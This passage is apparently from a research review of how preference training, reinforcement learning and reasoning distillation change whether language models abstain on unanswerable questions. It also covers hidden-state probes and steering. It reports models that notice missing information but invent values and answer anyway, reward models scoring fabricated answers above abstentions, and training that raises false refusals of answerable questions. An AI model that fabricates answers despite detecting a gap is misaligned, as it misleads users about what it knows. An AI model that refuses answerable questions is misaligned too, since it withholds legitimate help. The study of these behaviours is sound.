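| SFR-Judge-8B | 57% | 50% |
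| Ministral-8B | 74% | 30% |
| Ministral-8B after DPO on abstention pairs | 93% | 78% |

Skywork, a widely used reward model, scored the invented answer higher in all but about one of the pairs. This is the best available evidence that a reward model can score unsupported answers above abstentions. In theory, an assistant trained to raise that score would learn to answer questions even when the passage doesn't contain the answer.

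However, Skywork doesn't simply prefer answers to refusals. Oddly, it chose the refusal 30% of the time when the alternative was a supported answer, but only 2% of the time when the answer was invented. The supported answers came from an existing dataset, while a language model wrote the invented ones for the benchmark, so Skywork may have scored the invented answers higher because of their style.

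Most of the general-purpose models that Franzone and colleagues tested preferred the refusal in 28% to 36% of the unanswerable pairs. These figures are weaker evidence about reward models because the team scored each response by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens, which tends to favor shorter responses regardless of quality. Skywork has a dedicated scoring output, so this bias doesn't affect its result.

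One legal dataset, built to train better reward models, uses 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each question was paired with passages that either included the supporting text or left out both that text and related sections. Four language models answered from those passages, and another model labeled the responses. Abstentions always ranked above attempted answers when the supporting text was missing, and attempted answers ranked above abstentions when it was present.

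Length was a serious problem in these pairs. On unanswerable questions, the preferred abstentions averaged 12 tokens and the rejected answers 104, so a model could learn to prefer short responses without checking the passages. The answerable pairs favored longer responses. The team rewrote responses to make the lengths more similar. Training Ministral-8B on the original legal pairs together with the general ones raised its accuracy on the legal test from 59.3% to 66.0%, and using the rewritten pairs instead raised it to 84.9%. The test pairs were rewritten in a similar way, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the style. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024), which also has a category for appropriate abstention, keeps the chosen and rejected responses at similar lengths.

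Ministral-8B's improvement on the general benchmark is more informative than the legal score because the model got better both at answering answerable questions and at refusing unanswerable ones. If DPO had only made it favor refusals, its score on answerable questions would have fallen. Including the rejected responses in training was important, since DPO raised overall accuracy on the general benchmark by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for ordinary SFT on only the preferred responses from the same pairs.

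The preference for answering therefore results from how developers train reward models, and they can change it with suitable data. The study doesn't show how an assistant would behave after training against the improved reward model. The study's labels also came from language models applying a fixed rule, so they don't show what human raters would choose.

### Bare refusals and explained ones

Raters might dislike vague abstentions but accept ones that explain the problem. If someone asks about a Mark Twain book as if Orwell had written it, "I don't know" doesn't help them, while "Mark Twain wrote that book" probably gives them what they wanted. Both replies count as abstentions, so a study that mixes them could find no preference even if raters strongly favored the correction.

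Current evidence on whether raters and reward models prefer direct answers is only suggestive. The openings that Zhou and colleagues scored contain no explanation, so a reward model's low scores for them are a poor guide to how it would score a good correction. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports nearly equal refusal rates, about 72–73%, in the chosen and rejected responses of HH-RLHF. These rates are far too high for real refusals, so the detector was probably picking up ordinary wording, and their similarity is weak evidence that raters are indifferent.

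*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) has a more suitable design. It gives five reward models and GPT-4o the same queries with five styles of response and compares their scores with users' perceptions. But it covers refusals caused by safety guardrails, where the assistant could answer but won't. A user may resent that but not mind learning that a question has no answer. Using the same design with false-premise and underspecified questions would test the explanation directly, especially if it compared raters who knew about the defect in a question with raters who didn't.

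Some developers write the distinction into the reward. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a bare "I don't know" on an unanswerable question scores 0.3, one that also correctly identifies what is missing scores 1, and an attempted answer scores 0. On an answerable question, "I don't know" loses a point. The designers set these values using their own judgment of what makes an abstention useful, without using raters.

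If raters do prefer explained abstentions, the apparently conflicting results would be consistent. Preference training could remove empty hedges from answers to factual questions and still produce more corrections of false premises. The model would then sound more certain, but its abstention recall would rise, as Kirichenko and colleagues found for Tulu 3.

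## Training for reasoning and correct final answers

Preference training and training for correct final answers are often blamed for the same failure, since either could make a model more willing to answer, but the evidence on them is quite different. Tulu 3's abstention recall rose by 0.10 during DPO and fell by only 0.01 or 0.02 during reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The losses are much larger when developers train a model heavily on mathematics or turn it into a reasoning model, which writes out its working (the reasoning trace) before giving a final answer. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks scores answers against an answer key, so raters' preference for direct answers can't explain the losses.

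### Mathematics problems that all have answers

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained two base models and two instruction-tuned models on about 40,000 competition problems using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A correct answer earned 1 point, while wrong answers and refusals earned 0, so guessing was never worse than refusing. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

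Refusals of unanswerable questions fell in all four models. On UMWP, a set of word problems that people have labeled unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. In one altered competition problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, but the text no longer gives enough detail to identify the erased number. A model trained this way assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

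The refusal rates count only responses with the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box. A response that explained which detail was missing would have scored as an unsupported answer, though most people would call it an abstention. Starting rates were also low, between 0 and 0.2 on average, so most models' measured rates had little room to fall.

To restore refusals, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of the problems to make them unanswerable, for example by deleting a key number. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these, gave 1 point for refusing to answer them, and left the scoring of answerable problems unchanged. The table compares training on answerable problems alone with training on the mixture.

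| Model | Refusals on UMWP | Refusals on SelfAware | Accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.80 |

The remedy worked well on UMWP for the three larger models. The smallest model's refusals didn't rise much until 30% of the problems were unanswerable, and a 1% share had little effect on any model. Larger shares lowered accuracy on solvable mathematics more. With half the problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 0.55 to 0.45.

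The SelfAware column is harder to interpret. Its questions are factual or philosophical, and Shi and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, but they did not report how often the models refused factual questions that do have answers. A model that refused every factual question would score 1.00 here, while the human volunteers in Yin and colleagues' study missed more than a fifth of the unanswerable ones. A rate of 0.99 therefore fits indiscriminate refusal at least as well as good judgment. The training data may have encouraged some false refusals, because about 13% of the o3-mini rewrites the researchers checked were faulty. Where a faulty rewrite still had an answer, training rewarded the model for refusing it.

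Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, repeated the basic experiment with newer models and a broader score, which gives the most credit for asking for the missing fact, less for a formula that leaves it as a variable, and still less for a plain refusal. PPO on answerable problems cut this score from 22.8 to 8.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 29.2 to 5.3 for Qwen3-14B. The score for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 3.3 to 6.2, although it started too low to fall far.

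Qwen3-8B's rate of plain refusals, however, barely changed on UMWP (73% before PPO, 74% after) and rose from 46% to 52% on the altered competition problems. PPO seems to have made clarifying questions and conditional answers rarer without reducing plain refusals. This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero refusal rates in the earlier experiment. How much abstention declines evidently depends a lot on the starting model and on what counts as abstention.

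### Reasoning models and the models behind them

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models that their developers started from.

| Model | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| s1.1 32B | 0.43 | 0.80 |

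Recall fell by 24 percentage points on average, or about a third. Both reasoning models were trained on reasoning traces with supervised learning, so the loss is not unique to reinforcement learning. Imitating the traces could easily cause it if nearly all of them end in a definite answer. The traces may also reflect behavior learned through reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek used it to train R1, the model that the Llama version imitates.

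The loss also occurs in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are supposed to be strongest. Llama 3.3 already solved more than 97% of the complete problems in GSM8K and UMWP. The R1-distilled version was slightly less accurate on those problems and abstained much less on the incomplete ones.

Part of the measured drop may come from the test itself. Kirichenko and colleagues gave the reasoning models 4,000 tokens to think, then closed the trace and added the words "Final Answer" before the model wrote its response. The instruction-tuned models got no such cue. The cue probably makes "I don't know" less likely, but the study doesn't show by how much. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that the team could reach only through OpenAI's interface, scored 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69. The study doesn't compare o1 with the model OpenAI built it from, but the score suggests that a reasoning model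 can keep most of its ability to abstain.

More recent models show a similar pattern. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested six pairs of reasoning and instruction-tuned models, including pairs from the Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4 families. They used questions from AbstentionBench and from QuestBench, which includes grade-school problems with one quantity removed. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if so. Even with this help, every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering, while in four of the six pairs the instruction-tuned model was better at abstaining.

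The researchers attribute this difference to reasoning training. But their main statistic is the gap between answering and abstaining, which also widens when a model gets better at answering, so it can't show how much abstention itself declined. They also tested people on 24 of the questions, and all the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the 83 participants whose data the researchers kept.

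### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A reasoning trace can show whether a model missed the flaw in a question or detected it and tried to answer anyway. One of the altered questions in AbstentionBench asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 meters above the ground. The question offers four speeds to choose from but doesn't give the length of the ladder or the speed of its base.

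In its trace, s1.1 writes several times that the length is missing and that the user may have forgotten it. It then tries 5 meters, because textbook problems often use that length, and later 6 meters. When neither leads to one of the options, it works backwards from the options to find a ladder length that fits. The trace breaks off partway through, probably at the token limit. After the added "Final Answer" cue, the model picks 6√2 meters per second, which it had just described as very high.

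When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their judge the reasoning traces as well as the final responses, it found many more expressions of uncertainty, and abstention recall rose. But precision fell, which means the traces also expressed doubt about questions that did have answers. The effect was strongest for s1.1, whose design encourages it to write "Wait" and recheck its work. Doubt in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the model has identified a real defect in the question.

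Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for the first sentence in each trace that says information is missing. An LLM judge classified the sentences, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 against human labels. On unanswerable questions, this sentence appeared within roughly the first quarter of the trace. The models often then estimated the missing number, for instance by assuming a typical number of students on a campus.

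### Longer reasoning

If models identify missing information early in their reasoning but later dismiss the problem, shorter reasoning should lead to more abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by stopping s1.1's reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. As the token budget increased, accuracy on answerable questions rose, while abstention recall fell on UMWP and did not improve on GSM8K. The R1-distilled Llama showed the same trade-off on science and advanced mathematics questions. On GSM8K and UMWP, it usually stopped well before the limit, so changing the limit made little difference.

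Each model's results come from a single set of weights, so training can't explain them, but longer reasoning itself isn't necessarily harmful. A model that has to stop after 512 tokens may not have reached an answer, which makes abstaining easier. The o1 results were also mixed. Its recall on science questions was 0.63, 0.78 and 0.60 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, while its recall on the two mathematics sets changed by no more than 0.03.

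Better evidence about length comes from an experiment in which Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models with GRPO. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and abstaining on those counted as correct. They compared three rewards. One depended only on correctness, and another subtracted a penalty for every token over a minimum length. The third, which they call SURE, was

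0.5 + 0.5·a − 0.5·(n − k)/n

where a is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that says something is missing. Suppose a model correctly abstains after 20 sentences and first mentions the gap in the fifth. It earns 0.625, but it would have earned 1 if it had stopped right there.

| Reward | Average tokens on unanswerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
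|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | – |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | −0.02 |
| Correctness with a length penalty | 243 | −0.09 |
| SURE | 591 | −0.03 |

All three rewards raised abstention recall. The correctness-only reward barely shortened the traces, so a model can reason at length and still abstain. Shortening traces saves computation, but long traces are probably more a result of the problem than its cause.

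### From detection to abstention

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* measures how often models recognize that information is missing but answer anyway, as in the ladder example. It tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1 on a set of mostly mathematical problems with missing premises and on four parts of AbstentionBench, including the medical questions in MediQ. One LLM judge decided whether a response recognized that information was missing, and another decided whether the final answer abstained.

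The researchers tried three ways to increase abstention. The simplest was a prompt telling the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information, say so if anything was missing, and otherwise answer as briefly as possible. The second was GRPO on a mixture of complete and incomplete problems, where abstaining earned 1 point on an incomplete problem and lost 1 point on a complete one. The third was their own method, Judge-Then-Solve.

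| Model and method | Detects the gap | Abstains | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3, prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3, GRPO | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, GRPO | 64.7% | 52.7% | 0.6% |
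| R1-distilled Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% |

The paper reports a detection rate for Qwen3 after GRPO of 77.8% in its text but 69.4% in its tables. The lower figure is more likely to be right because it matches the reported 91.7% abstention rate in cases where the model detected a gap.

GRPO raised abstention mainly by making Qwen3 abstain more often when it detected a gap. The share of detected gaps on which it abstained rose from 40% before GRPO to 91.7% after, while detection itself rose from 52.9% to 69.4%. The rise in detection alone would have lifted overall abstention only to about 28%, compared with about 49% for the rise in abstention after detection.

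The prompt did about as well as GRPO without changing any weights. Much of the ability to abstain evidently survives reasoning training, which mostly changes the model's default behavior. Not every prompt works this well. When Tong and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to express its uncertainty, it scored only 9.6 on their benchmark. Prompting a model to check for missing information before it starts is more specific, which may be why it helped more.

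Judge-Then-Solve builds that check into the response. The model must first list what the question provides, state whether anything is missing, and then write "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". If it writes "UNANSWERABLE", it must stop reasoning and abstain. In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices, and the question is how many slices are left. The model points out that the question doesn't give the pizza's total number of slices and declines to answer. Judge-Then-Solve taught this format with SFT on 1,091 examples, then used GRPO to reward a well-formed verdict, a final response that matches it, and the right behavior for the question. A small extra term favored shorter traces when the model failed to abstain on an incomplete problem.

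With this method, both models abstained in over 99% of the cases where they detected a gap, but the format allows no other response after a verdict of "UNANSWERABLE". Nearly all the remaining failures were gaps that the models never detected. Qwen3 detected no more gaps than it did with the prompt.

The format also helped one model much more than the other. The researchers trained versions with the same kind of warm-up and length term but without the opening verdict. For the R1-distilled model, adding the verdict raised abstention from 61.1% to 88.5%. For Qwen3, it raised abstention only from 69.2% to 72.4%, while false refusals rose from 1.6% to 5.3%. They ran each training setup once, so the small Qwen3 gain could be due to chance.

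### The reward, the data and the method

The training method does not seem to be the main cause, since reinforcement learning and supervised training have each raised abstention in some cases and lowered it in others. Reinforcement learning reduced refusals when every problem had an answer and increased them when some did not. Supervised training on traces lowered abstention in s1.1 and the R1-distilled Llama, while the supervised warm-up for Judge-Then-Solve made Qwen3 so cautious that it answered only 76.8% of answerable questions. Reinforcement learning then brought that figure back up to about 95%.

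Tong and colleagues varied the training problems and the reward on the same starting models. One version used Shi and colleagues' remedy, which includes unanswerable problems in training and gives a point for saying "I don't know". Another gave a graded reward of 1 for asking for the missing fact, 0.6 for giving a conditional formula, 0.3 for a plain refusal, −0.3 for answering from a stated assumption, and −1 for inventing the fact without saying so. (*Abstain-R1* also gives extra reward for naming what is missing.) The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

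| Reinforcement learning | Missing-premise score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 83.7% |
| Answerable problems only | 8.7 | 93.9% |
| Some unanswerable, point for "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% |
| Some unanswerable, graded reward | 51.7 | 91.5% |

Adding unanswerable problems had by far the largest effect, including for Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The graded reward mostly changed the form of the abstentions. Plain refusals appeared early in training, and clarifying questions and conditional answers gradually replaced some of them. The graded reward's 3-point lead on the benchmark is partly due to the benchmark ranking responses in the same order as the reward. On UMWP, the simpler reward produced slightly more abstention (95% against 91%).

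The loss of accuracy on answerable problems depends on the share of unanswerable problems in the training mixture. In shorter training runs with the graded reward, a 10% share gave a missing-premise score of 28.3 and a GSM8K accuracy of 92.5%, while a 50% share gave 53.2 and 82.1%. The accuracy figures count false refusals and wrong answers together, so it is unclear whether the models became worse at mathematics or just more reluctant to answer. The GRPO results for Qwen3 suggest that the loss can be small when the model loses a point for abstaining on a complete problem. False refusals rose only to 1.0%, and the model did no worse on a separate set of hard competition problems.

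The most likely cause is therefore a training set in which abstaining is never rewarded. Giving no reward for refusals on answerable problems doesn't necessarily eliminate abstention, since Shi and colleagues kept that rule in their mixture and refusals still rose sharply. But these experiments can't fully separate the effect of the data from the effect of the reward, because each unanswerable problem also came with a reward for abstaining on it. Researchers could separate the two by including unanswerable problems and giving every response to them a reward of 0. In theory, that should do little to restore abstention.

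## Evidence from inside models before and after tuning

The reasoning model's written reasoning in the ladder example shows that it detected the missing length before answering anyway. Models that answer directly leave no such record, so researchers look at their hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes for every token at each layer. If the hidden states differ between answerable and unanswerable questions even when the model answers both, better abstention may only require changing how the model responds. If they don't differ, training has to improve the model's ability to detect that a question is unanswerable.

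Base models also have hidden states, so researchers could use the same methods to compare them with tuned models and see which of these properties change with tuning. Few studies have made that comparison, and much of the best evidence concerns unfamiliar names, which are only one source of unanswerable questions.

### Probes, features and steering

A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to predict a label, such as whether a question has an answer. One basic method subtracts the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, which gives a direction v. A new question with hidden state h gets the score v · h, and the probe labels it unanswerable if the score is above a threshold. An accurate probe shows that the hidden states contain information about whether a question has an answer, but it doesn't show that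 the model uses that information.

A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many respond to something recognizable, such as the names of athletes. Researchers infer each feature's meaning afterward from the text that activates it, and they can be wrong.

In a **steering experiment**, researchers replace h with h + αv while the model is running and see how the response changes. If abstention rises when α is positive and falls when it is negative, the direction v has a causal effect on abstention. It may still be unrelated to recognizing unanswerable questions, since a direction that only made "I don't know" more likely would give the same result. Testing answerable questions as well helps distinguish these two possibilities. Researchers can also erase a direction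 to see whether the model's normal behavior depends on it.

### Missing information in the hidden states

In an early test, reported in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models questions with passages that did not always contain the answer. For each model and dataset, they trained a probe on 800 examples, using the hidden state at the first token of the response. The table gives F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions with Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model. The last column gives the score a detector would get by calling every question unanswerable, calculated from the share of questions that were unanswerable.

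| Dataset | Model's responses | Responses with a hint | Probe, no hint | Everything "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 57.4 |

The model usually answered unanswerable questions when given no hint that they might be unanswerable, but the probe could still identify many of them. The Natural Questions result is weaker evidence than it seems because 69% of the test questions were unanswerable. The other two probe scores are well above the values in the last column, so they are good evidence that the hidden states contained information about whether a question was answerable.

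The hint raised the responses' scores to about the probe's level but hardly changed the probe's own scores (89.9 without it and 89.4 with it on SQuAD 2.0), so it seems to have changed mostly what the model said. Recognition may also have been weaker when models answered unanswerable questions anyway. In plots of the hidden states, those questions lay between the answerable ones and the ones that models had correctly flagged.

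Slobodkin and colleagues tested whether models use this information by erasing the answerability direction from a larger model, Flan-UL2, as it began its response. The model's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so its abstentions depended partly on that direction.

A probe can also pick up clues that are visible in the response. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models write out answers, a simple baseline using 10 features of the answer text matches or beats probes on hidden states. Slobodkin and colleagues compared their probes with the model's input layer but not with the answer text, so their probes may have partly detected what kind of answer the model was about to give. The 2026 paper also found some hidden knowledge under stricter conditions. In a task about where an ant ends up on a grid, a probe scored 0.70 on short paths and the model's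 own output preferences scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On long paths, both were close to chance.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used one direction for both probing and steering in Llama 3 8B Instruct and the tuned Gemma 3 12B. As a probe, it identified 83.6% of unanswerable questions in Llama and 81.9% in Gemma, averaged over four reading datasets. It transferred fairly well to datasets other than the one it was derived from, with recall falling by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for an ordinary trained classifier.

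The steering results show how closely recognition and response overlap.

| Steering | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push toward abstaining | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Strongest push toward answering | 19.4% | 2.0% |

When pushed hard enough along this direction, the models abstained on nearly every question, whether or not the passage contained the answer. The direction therefore largely controls abstention in general. This is partly because Lavi and colleagues tried many candidate directions and kept the one that most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable".

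Both studies show that an assistant can fail to mention a gap that its hidden states encode. Because they used only tuned models, they don't show whether tuning created that mismatch.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

Research on unfamiliar names gives the clearest evidence that tuning reuses something already in the base model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders trained on a Google Gemma 2 base model to find features that indicate whether the model recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about.

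*Do I Know This Entity?* then used these features to steer the chat version of the model. Depending on the feature, the model either refused questions about known entities or made up details about unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused. The features also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the question, where the model begins its answer.

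The features came from the base model, so the signal must have existed before chat tuning. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that tuning repurposed it for refusals. That reading is reasonable, but the result doesn't show how much tuning strengthened the link between an unfamiliar name and a refusal.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a finished assistant. Itai and colleagues summarize the work. A circuit, or group of connected features, pushes the model to decline to answer by default. When a question names something familiar, other features suppress that default and the model answers. The Anthropic team could cause both refusals and invented answers by changing these features directly.

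A misfire happens when the model suppresses its default refusal without having the fact it needs. For example, a user might ask about one of a well-known scientist's minor papers. The scientist's name could be familiar enough to turn off the refusal, and if the model can't recall the paper, it may invent a title.

Together, the two studies suggest that models learn to recognize names during pretraining and to refuse by default during tuning. A base model is unlikely to decline by default, because in its training text a mention of a person is usually followed by information about them. But this division is an inference, because the Anthropic study did not compare Haiku with its base model.

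### Errors about familiar subjects

Whether a model recognizes a name is a poor guide to whether its answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and that a model can recall a false association in much the same way as a fact.

They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual statements to complete and divided the errors into two types. An "associated" error draws on a strong link between the subject and the wrong answer, as when a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". An "unassociated" error has no such link, as when a model guesses "Portland" as the birthplace of someone it has no information about. To classify an error, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output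 changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated.

The table shows how well different signals separated each type of error from correct answers in Llama. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
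| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views alone did nearly as well as the probe on unassociated errors, even though they contain no information from inside the model. Much of what looks like a model detecting its own ignorance could therefore be a response to how well known the subject is. The probe retained some ability to detect associated errors, but probably too little to be useful.

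Cheang and colleagues then trained Llama to refuse. They trained one version on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions that the original model had answered correctly, so the training did not usefully help it tell errors from correct answers about familiar subjects. Another version, trained to refuse associated errors instead, refused only 33% of new questions that had produced such errors.

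This is strong evidence against treating "I don't know" training as a general cure for false answers. It is less direct evidence about unanswerable questions, because every question in the study has an answer. The study also classified relatively few errors as associated (1,406 in Llama, compared with 7,381 unassociated ones), but these made up 14% of all responses about the most popular subjects, compared with 1% about the least popular.

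### Base and tuned models compared

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, its Instruct version and the Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint. They gave the models simple statements, such as the false claim that Seattle is in France, and derived a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones.

This truth direction hardly changed with tuning. On six test sets, a probe trained on the base model classified the tuned models' hidden states with accuracy less than 4 percentage points away from that of probes trained on the tuned models themselves. Du and colleagues also copied hidden states from true statements into false ones within each model to see which positions changed its verdict, and found that the base and tuned models stored facts in nearly the same places. Hidden states copied from the base model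 into the tuned models almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. Tuning therefore seems to have added new representations of facts while keeping the old ones usable. Khalil and Mourad found that some facts were harder to elicit from Gemma 3 after tuning. Du and colleagues tested different models, but their results favor a problem with retrieval over the loss of stored facts as the explanation.

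Their result is consistent with Cheang and colleagues' finding. A truth direction can only reflect what the model has learned, so if a model has learned that Obama was born in Chicago, it may well represent that false claim as true.

The direction for refusing harmful requests changed much more. Adding the Instruct model's refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in a test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Results for the SFT checkpoint were more mixed. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing that direction did not reduce its refusals of harmful ones. Tuning seems to have mostly preserved the representation of truth and changed how the model refuses. It isn't clear that this also applies to unanswerable questions, because refusing to explain how to build a bomb may involve different parts of the model from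 correcting a false premise.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found signs that tuning also adds new features. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for both models. Each feature has a direction vector in each model, and a feature whose vector in the base model is close to zero appears specific to the chat model.

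An earlier version of this method overcounted new features. Its training penalty could shrink a weak base direction to zero, or make a concept appear new when the base model represented it through a different combination of features. Minder and colleagues corrected for both problems and still found features specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

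The feature for false information is the most relevant because a false premise is false information supplied by the user. This feature is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning only attaches new responses to signals the base model already has. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that base models can represent a statement as false when asked to judge it, as in Du and colleagues' test, while chat tuning adds a feature that responds when a user asserts something false in conversation.

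In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) compared how well hidden states and outputs predict whether a model will answer correctly. On multiple-choice questions, prediction scores averaged 0.08 higher for tuned Qwen and Llama models than for their base versions when a probe read the hidden state before the response. The difference was 0.29 when the predictor was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Tuning may therefore affect output much more than internal recognition.

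However, the 0.29 figure is probably inflated. A tuned model usually picks the option with the highest probability, so the probability of the correct option nearly determines whether the model will be right. That explains the tuned models' near-perfect scores of 0.974 to 0.999. Base models often write filler before answering, which makes the same probability much less informative. The probe may also have read base models too early, since their scores improved by 0.030 after one more token, compared with 0.005 for tuned models.

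Larger tuned models were more confident in some of their mistakes. Yeom and colleagues looked at errors where the model gave at least 20% probability to the possible first tokens of the correct answer but started with a different word. In tuned Qwen models, the average probability of that wrong first word rose from 0.31 in the smallest model to 0.57 in the largest, while in base models it stayed around 0.30. This resembles Moon's finding that preference training exaggerates confidence without destroying the information in it.

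None of these three comparisons used questions with false premises or missing context. The Tulu 3 checkpoints would be a good place to test missing-context questions, because recall on them fell sharply at SFT. If a probe could detect missing details equally well before and after SFT, then SFT probably changed the model's answers rather than its recognition that details are missing. If the probe also got worse, SFT probably damaged that recognition.

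### From unfamiliar names to other unanswerable questions

The evidence on familiar and unfamiliar names applies most directly to obscure facts. It also extends fairly well to invented entities, such as the novel *Starlight Reverie*, because a model has no facts to recall in either case. It gives only weak support for conclusions about unanswerable questions in general.

A feature for unknown names can't detect the false premise about Orwell and "Tom Sawyer", because both names are familiar. The mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku should therefore suppress the default refusal and let the model answer. The feature would not help much with the question about Betty and James either. The model might decline because it knows nothing about either person, but it would then be just as likely to decline if the passage contained the answer.

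Lavi and colleagues tested whether the directions from their reading datasets also work on other kinds of question, adjusting only the threshold. F1 was 71% to 79% on SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions are mostly open or subjective, but only 59% to 62% on CREPE, a set of forum questions with false premises. Guessing would score about 50% on a balanced set, so the directions, which signal missing information, help only a little in spotting false premises.

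Itai and colleagues found a similar mix of shared and separate signals in Qwen3-4B. They derived a separate direction for each of three categories: ambiguous questions, fictional entities and harmful requests. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 between ambiguity and fictional entities, 0.19 between fictional entities and harmful requests, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harmful requests. These values are low but well above the similarities for random directions, which were within about 0.02 of zero.

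Ambiguity was also harder to detect. In the middle layers, hidden states for fictional and real entities separated clearly, but those for ambiguous and clear questions did not. A missing qualifier, such as the year of a film, may affect the hidden states less than an invented name does.

Steering with one direction nevertheless affected other kinds of question. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model stopped expressing doubt about a fictional film character and said an invented actress had played her. Adding directions also increased abstention on answerable questions. Itai and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2026 study by Joad and colleagues, in which different reasons for refusing had distinct directions but steering along any of them had much the same effect.

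Models may have separate signals for different problems with a question, which feed into a partly shared tendency to abstain. Tuning could then change abstention by altering that shared tendency, the individual signals, or the connections between them. Tulu 3's recall rose on most kinds of questions but fell on questions with missing context. A change to the shared tendency alone should have moved recall in the same direction on every kind, so tuning probably also changed something specific to questions with missing context, such as how well the model detects a missing detail or how strongly a multiple-choice format pushes it to pick an option.

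## Experiments that train models to recognise unanswerable questions

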